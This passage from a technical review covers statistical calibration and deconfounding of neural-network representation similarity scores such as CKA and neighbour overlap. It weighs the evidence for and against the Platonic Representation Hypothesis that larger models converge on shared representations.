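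Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum is not enough. Each of the 768 unrelated pairs has a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, so about 38 will do so on average. In artificial models with 2 to 128 layers and d/n = 8, both the raw maximum and the maximum of separately calibrated scores rose with the number of layers. The maximum stayed stable when the calibration repeated the search over all pairs for each shuffle of the inputs.

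### When calibration reverses an order

The p-value of a calibrated maximum is valid, but the calibrated maximum is a poor measure of how similar two models are. The highest score and the threshold can come from different layers. Suppose the raw score of 0.60 in the example above was the best of two layer pairs:

| Layer pair | Raw CKA | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 0.60 | 0.05 |
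| Late layers | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The maximum score comes from the middle layers, but the threshold of about 0.45 comes from the late layers, so the calibrated maximum is 0.27. Calibrating the middle layers alone would give 0.55/0.95 = 0.58, which is higher than the other models' 0.44. In this case, the reversal is an artefact of a high-dimensional layer that the search did not select.

Shi and colleagues work out when calibration reverses the order of two scores. The calibrated score equals 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score and τ is the threshold, so the models with the higher raw score rank lower if their value of (1 − s)/(1 − τ) is larger. This happens only if the threshold rises by more than the raw score. For example, if the raw score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the order reverses when the threshold rises from 0.10 to more than 0.28.

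Their result assumes that the threshold of a maximum lies near the largest chance level among the layer pairs, an assumption they confirmed in four families of language models. If that level is the same in both comparisons, calibration cannot reverse the order of two scores that differ by more than the uncertainty in the thresholds. Debiased CKA meets this condition, as does neighbour overlap when k and n are fixed, but ordinary CKA does not because its chance level varies with effective dimension.

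The same mathematics applies to a pair of layers chosen in advance, where a reversal can be a genuine correction. For a search over layers, debiased CKA is safer than ordinary CKA, but the search still needs calibration when there are few inputs.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling corrects for similarity that would arise with any pairing of the inputs. But two networks with random weights can be similar under the true pairing alone, because both partly preserve the distances between the inputs. For two random linear layers of width d, the true CKA is approximately

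d / (d + effective dimension of the inputs)

With an effective dimension of 100, this similarity is 0.39 at width 64, 0.88 at width 768 and 0.98 at width 4,096. It grows with width even though the networks have learned nothing, and neither shuffling the inputs nor adding more of them will remove it.

Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs. According to the formula, linear layers can produce this result only if the effective dimension of the inputs is much higher than the number of coordinates in each layer. Photographs usually vary mostly along a few directions, so their effective dimension is more likely to be lower than the number of coordinates.

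Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove the inherited part by regression. If K is a layer's Gram matrix and K⁰ that of the inputs, they compute

corrected K = K − αK⁰, with α = Σ K_ij K⁰_ij / Σ (K⁰_ij)²

They do the same for the second layer, set negative eigenvalues of the corrected matrices to zero, and calculate CKA from the results. Without the eigenvalue step, and with centred matrices, this amounts to a partial correlation:

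corrected CKA = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here c is the CKA between the two layers, and a and b are their CKAs with the inputs. If all three are 0.99, the corrected score is 0.50. If c is 0.95 and a and b are both 0.90, the corrected score is 0.74, so the pair with the lower raw score has the higher corrected score.

Cui and colleagues found that correction reversed the ranking of two pairs of networks when they compared the first layers of ResNets on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy had 0.95. After correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72. The noisy pair's corrected score of 0.43 could be due to chance, because the correction does not remove the chance level. With 20 images, two unrelated matrices with an effective dimension of 8 would score 8/19 = 0.42 on average.

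In a larger test, they compared an ImageNet classifier with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks, which they made by adding noise to the weights or permuting them:

| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, permuted weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, permuted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
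| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The correction helps in blocks 2 to 4, but from block 5 on it detects almost nothing. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. Another possible reason is that the correction assumes a linear relation between the similarities in the inputs and those in the layer. Adding polynomial terms hardly improved the fit, but this does not rule out other kinds of dependence.

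The benefit of the correction varied widely in other tests. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on text in four languages and checked whether the model changed less when the new text was more like English. The rank correlation between text similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. For predicting differences in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

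Similarity inherited from the inputs belongs in the score when the goal is to measure how similar two layers are, but not when the goal is to measure only the similarity that training produced. The correction also needs a single Gram matrix of inputs for both networks, which does not exist when one network receives a picture and the other its caption.

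## A disputed case: do larger models represent the world more alike?

Several studies conclude that larger neural networks represent their inputs more alike than smaller ones do. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing similarity scores across networks of different widths. Their conclusion therefore depends on the choice of score, the correction for chance, the choice of layers and even the scaling of the activations.

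### Early results on wide networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of several widths from different random starting weights. CKA between matching layers of two equally wide networks rose towards 1 as the networks got wider. It levelled off at smaller widths for early layers than for late ones. Morcos and colleagues had found a similar rise with CCA, using the same number of channels from every network.

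Some of this rise would occur without any learning, because random layers that receive the same inputs also become more similar as they get wider. For random linear layers of two different widths d₁ and d₂, the true CKA is about

1 / √((1 + D/d₁)(1 + D/d₂))

where D is the effective dimension of the inputs. But this formula leads to a prediction that turned out wrong for the trained networks. With D = 100, two random layers of width 64 have a CKA of 0.39, while a layer of width 64 and an extremely wide one have 0.62. A narrow random network should therefore resemble a very wide one more than it resembles another narrow one. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. The formula is only a rough guide to nonlinear networks, but the mismatch suggests that inherited similarity is not the whole explanation.

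Nguyen and colleagues then found a case where size makes networks less alike. They computed CKA between all pairs of layers within one ResNet. In very wide or very deep networks, a large block of consecutive layers scored as nearly identical to each other. A second network, trained from different random initial weights, also had a block, but it did not resemble the first network's block. Layers outside the blocks were similar across networks.

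The dominant directions in these layers explain both observations. If a single principal direction holds most of the variance in each of two layers, their CKA is approximately the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along those directions. Within a network, each layer of the block passes the same dominant direction on to the next, so the correlation and CKA are both close to 1. Another network has a different dominant direction. If its correlation with the first is 0.3, CKA is about 0.09, however well the remaining directions match. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first principal component, the blocks largely disappeared. Chance levels can't explain the blocks, because the study used a debiased estimator.

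The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, and smaller networks also developed them when trained on less data. Width alone therefore doesn't make representations converge.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and texts are the shadows in this comparison, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

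Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Nguyen and colleagues' blocks are a reason for caution about this second argument, since a network that can express a good representation may still settle on an idiosyncratic one when data are scarce. However, Huh and colleagues expect convergence to require more data and more varied tasks as well as larger models.

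Their main measure is neighbour overlap. In one experiment, they compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and grouped them by how many tasks from a standard benchmark they could solve. The models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were.

The experiment at the centre of the later dispute compares vision models, which are given pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which are given their captions. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and text together, had the highest overlap, but it fell after fine-tuning on image classification. Language models that overlapped more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics.

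*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. If both dogs and distant foxes trigger a state, the correlation doesn't show whether the state represents only dogs or both dogs and distant foxes, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The objection also limits what similarity scores can show, because they compare models with each other and not with the world. Rising scores would support the claim that models converge, but not that they converge on reality.

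### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision–language experiment with 12 language models from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. They used 1,024 captioned pictures and, like Huh and colleagues, took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then calibrated this maximum against shuffled pairings. For each score, they calculated how strongly it correlated with the language models' capability ranking:

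| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the convergence seen in global scores such as CKA came mostly from width and the search over layers, while the convergence in neighbours is real. They propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with identical distances also have identical neighbours, but models can have identical neighbours without having identical distances. A comparison with video encoders gave the same pattern.

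The first two columns also show that, before calibration, linear CKA followed capability as closely as neighbour overlap did. This corrects *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

The dispute is about the trend, not about whether any similarity exists. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues describe the calibrated CKA scores as showing no systematic increase, although a correlation of 0.45 is not zero.

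The row for debiased CKA is hard to explain. Its chance level is already zero, and with 1,024 inputs the search over layers adds almost nothing, so calibration should barely change the correlation. When Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on a partly different set of models, the correlation only fell from 0.37 to 0.36. They don't explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, this row is weak evidence against global convergence.

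#### Width in real vision models

To check that width matters in real networks, Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 pictures. The threshold that CKA had to exceed rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). They attribute this to width alone because the number of inputs was fixed. But the larger models in these families are also deeper, and the chance level follows effective dimension, which happens to grow with width here. The result shows that raw CKA scores from small and large vision models have different chance levels, but not that the number of coordinates is the cause.

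#### Do the models agree on distances?

Gröger and colleagues also argue that different models place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. As evidence, they use CKA with an RBF kernel of very small bandwidth, which gives weight only to the closest inputs. Raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most pairs of models showed no significant similarity.

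This test has little power to detect agreement. Any two wide layers score near 1 when the bandwidth is this small, so a calibrated score may be zero only because the kernel has discarded the distances it was supposed to compare. With larger bandwidths, the similarity was significant, although its increase with model size flattened after calibration.

### Which layer sets the threshold?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the loss of the CKA trend can come from calibrating a maximum over layers. They used Gröger and colleagues' 17 vision models and the same 1,024 captioned pictures, but followed each language-model family separately. The values below are rank correlations between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models:

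| Family | Sizes | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

For the best layers, calibration removed or reversed the trend in three model families, but the trend remained in Pythia. At a depth fixed in advance, the trend stayed positive in all four families.

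The BLOOMZ results show that calibrating the best score can mislead, because the score and its threshold mostly come from different layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the average best CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold from 0.135 to 0.184, so the calibrated score hardly changed, going from about 0.23 to 0.25. In 112 of 136 pairs of models, the best score came from the last tenth of the network, whereas for every size but one the threshold came from the first two layers of the language model, where effective dimension is highest. The threshold for the layers that had the best score stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. With that threshold, the calibrated score would have risen from about 0.25 to about 0.30.

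This explanation does not work for LLaMA-1, where the highest scores and the highest chance levels both occur in late layers. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the best score by only 0.014. When Shi and colleagues used the threshold of the best-scoring layers instead, the trend was still strongly negative, at −0.91. In this family, calibration seems to have removed an increase that was due to chance, as Gröger and colleagues intended.

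Debiased CKA avoids the choice of threshold. For the best layers, its calibrated trend was 0.84 in BLOOMZ, 0.90 in Pythia, 0.44 in OpenLLaMA and −0.38 in LLaMA-1. In the middle and last layers, it was between 0.50 and 1.00 in every family. These results favour some global convergence with size, but the trend in LLaMA-1 depends on the layer. Neighbour overlap was also not perfectly consistent, with a trend for the best layers of 1.00 in three families but 0.38 in LLaMA-1.

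Shi and colleagues predicted from the features of the individual models that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10. The trend fell by only 0.03. The thresholds matched the prediction, but the raw scores rose by 0.024 for each doubling of model size, while the thresholds rose by 0.006. Calibration therefore doesn't necessarily remove CKA trends.

The number of layers had almost no effect on the shuffled score. On average, searching over all layer pairs raised the mean shuffled score by only 0.00006 above that of the single pair with the highest chance level. Gröger and colleagues' warning about deep models is correct for artificial layers that all have the same chance level, but in these models one high-dimensional layer affects the shuffled score far more than the number of layer pairs searched does.

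#### The test with 128 components

Shi and colleagues also tested width directly. They reduced each model's representations to their first 128 principal components, computed CKA at a fixed depth and subtracted the mean of the shuffled scores. Across the BLOOMZ models, the size trend did not change in the middle layers but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 in the last layers.

The number of coordinates therefore does not drive this trend. But the models still have different spectra after being cut to 128 components, so changes in effective dimension may still affect the scores. The test result is also compatible with the 0.88 correlation in the vision models, because a threshold can rise with width without producing the whole trend in the score.

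#### Did the original loss replicate?

When Shi and colleagues pooled all their models, as Gröger and colleagues had done, calibration lowered the correlation for CKA from 0.50 to 0.40 and left the correlation for neighbour overlap at 0.51. The drop was therefore 0.10 larger for CKA than for overlap (95% interval −0.02 to 0.24, which includes zero), whereas in the original study it was 0.40 larger. Shi and colleagues did not include the largest LLaMA, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

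One of Shi and colleagues' secondary analyses supports the Aristotelian view. They measured how scores changed with the size of the vision models instead of the language models, after subtracting the shuffled mean. Neighbour overlap rose with size, with a trend of 0.71, while the trend for CKA was −0.04. Because they used only the last layers, a search over layers cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the chance level of the larger vision models may have grown faster than the models' scores, but they did not test this.

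### A change of preprocessing reverses the trend

Huh and colleagues' preprocessing clips extreme activations and then scales each vector to length 1. Shi and colleagues repeated the fixed-depth comparison without the clipping. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, after subtraction of the shuffled mean, the results were:

| Score | Range across sizes, with clipping | Trend | Range, without clipping | Trend |
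|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.113–0.130 | 0.70 | 0.007–0.014 | −1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.034–0.041 | 0.84 | 0.018–0.024 | −0.92 |

Without clipping, CKA fell at every step up in size for all 17 vision models. The drop from about 0.12 to 0.01 fits the known effect of outliers on CKA, which is a good reason to clip. But the neighbour trend reverses as well, which is a problem for both hypotheses.

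The table also shows that the differences are small. With clipping, the average overlap varied only between 3.4% and 4.1% above chance, so the rank correlation of 0.84 does not indicate strong convergence. In the middle layers, even the model with the highest overlap shares fewer than one in twenty neighbours with a vision model beyond chance. Last layers can score higher, and the overlap also depends on the number of inputs.

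Pythia's CKA trend is similarly fragile. For the best layers, calibration left it at 0.89 with clipping but lowered it from 0.68 to −0.06 without clipping.

### Is the shared structure only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap is local and uses only the identity of neighbours, while CKA is global and uses the size of distances. If the trend in one measure survives calibration and the trend in the other does not, either difference could be responsible.

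They therefore constructed a global score that ignores the size of distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length:

1. Start with all inputs unconnected.
2. Go through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the farthest, and link a pair if no chain of links connects it yet.
3. Stop when all n inputs are connected, which takes n − 1 links.
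4. Build such a tree for each representation, and divide the number of links they share by n − 1.

This score has the same chance level at every width. A tree over n inputs contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so a link from one tree appears in a randomly relabelled second tree with probability 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

On the same 204 pairs of models, with calibrated best-layer scores, tree overlap generally rose with model capacity, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to a global structure. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

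The near-perfect correlation also raises doubt, because the two scores could be measuring the same thing. Shi and colleagues point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, since no shorter link could connect that input. These links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures agreement on the single nearest neighbour.

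Models shared the remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, more often than chance in 93% of pairs in the middle layers and in all pairs in the last layers. So the models agree on more than nearest neighbours. It is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. In BLOOMZ, the trend for these links was −0.16 in the middle layers and 0.57 in the last layers, and neither trend was statistically significant.

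#### Requiring similar distances

You and colleagues also tested agreement on distances, and their method is better than a kernel with a tiny bandwidth. They divided all distances in a model by their 90th percentile and gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|difference between the logarithms of the two distances| / τ)

A smaller τ demands closer agreement. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01. Relative to the scores without weights, the models kept:

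| τ | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The decline follows from the formula. The increase with model capacity also flattened as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees, and this result is more informative. A distance measure based on the local shape of the data gave the same pattern.

We would expect roughly these percentages if the scaled distances of shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20%. Differences of that size do not obviously show a failure to share geometry, and τ = 0.01 is an extremely strict test. Effective dimension also affects the result, because it influences how far the nearest neighbours lie below the 90th percentile. Two models with different spectra could therefore have different scaled distances even if they ranked all pairs of inputs in the same order.

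Different training objectives could produce such a pattern. Shi and colleagues prove that in an idealized model, two common contrastive objectives, which train a network to bring related inputs together, eventually produce distances that are in the same order but stretched differently. But in real networks trained on 500,000 images, the two objectives led to different neighbours in all 64 pairs of runs. The theorem has not been shown to explain trained models.

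### Few sizes per family

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have three sizes, which can appear in six orders, so a perfect increase within either family has a probability of 1/6 if size has no effect. Using 17 vision models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them are compared with the same three language models. BLOOMZ has five sizes, so the probability falls to 1/120, and Pythia has seven. Pooling families gives more data points but mixes the effect of size with differences in training data and architecture.

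Depth and width also grow together in the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families, and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model was trained on more text than the smaller ones. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison because all seven models saw the same data in the same order and depth does not rise steadily with size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 blocks, while the 410-million-parameter model has 24. CKA, debiased CKA and neighbour overlap, all computed with clipping, rise with model size in this family. But width still grows with the number of parameters, from 512 to 4,096, so we cannot tell even from Pythia whether a wider model with the same number of parameters would be more similar to a vision model.

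The evidence best supports a limited version of Huh and colleagues' claim, that with their preprocessing, more capable language models tend to share more near neighbours with vision models. Gröger and colleagues show that a rise in raw CKA is not enough to establish global convergence, because the chance level can rise too. Their results do not rule out global convergence, because Shi and colleagues found positive fixed-depth trends in all four families. But those trends come from few models and depend on clipping, so the question remains open, as Shi and colleagues also conclude. Results from You and colleagues support the view that models agree more reliably on which inputs belong together than on exact distances, but only weakly support convergence beyond the nearest neighbours.
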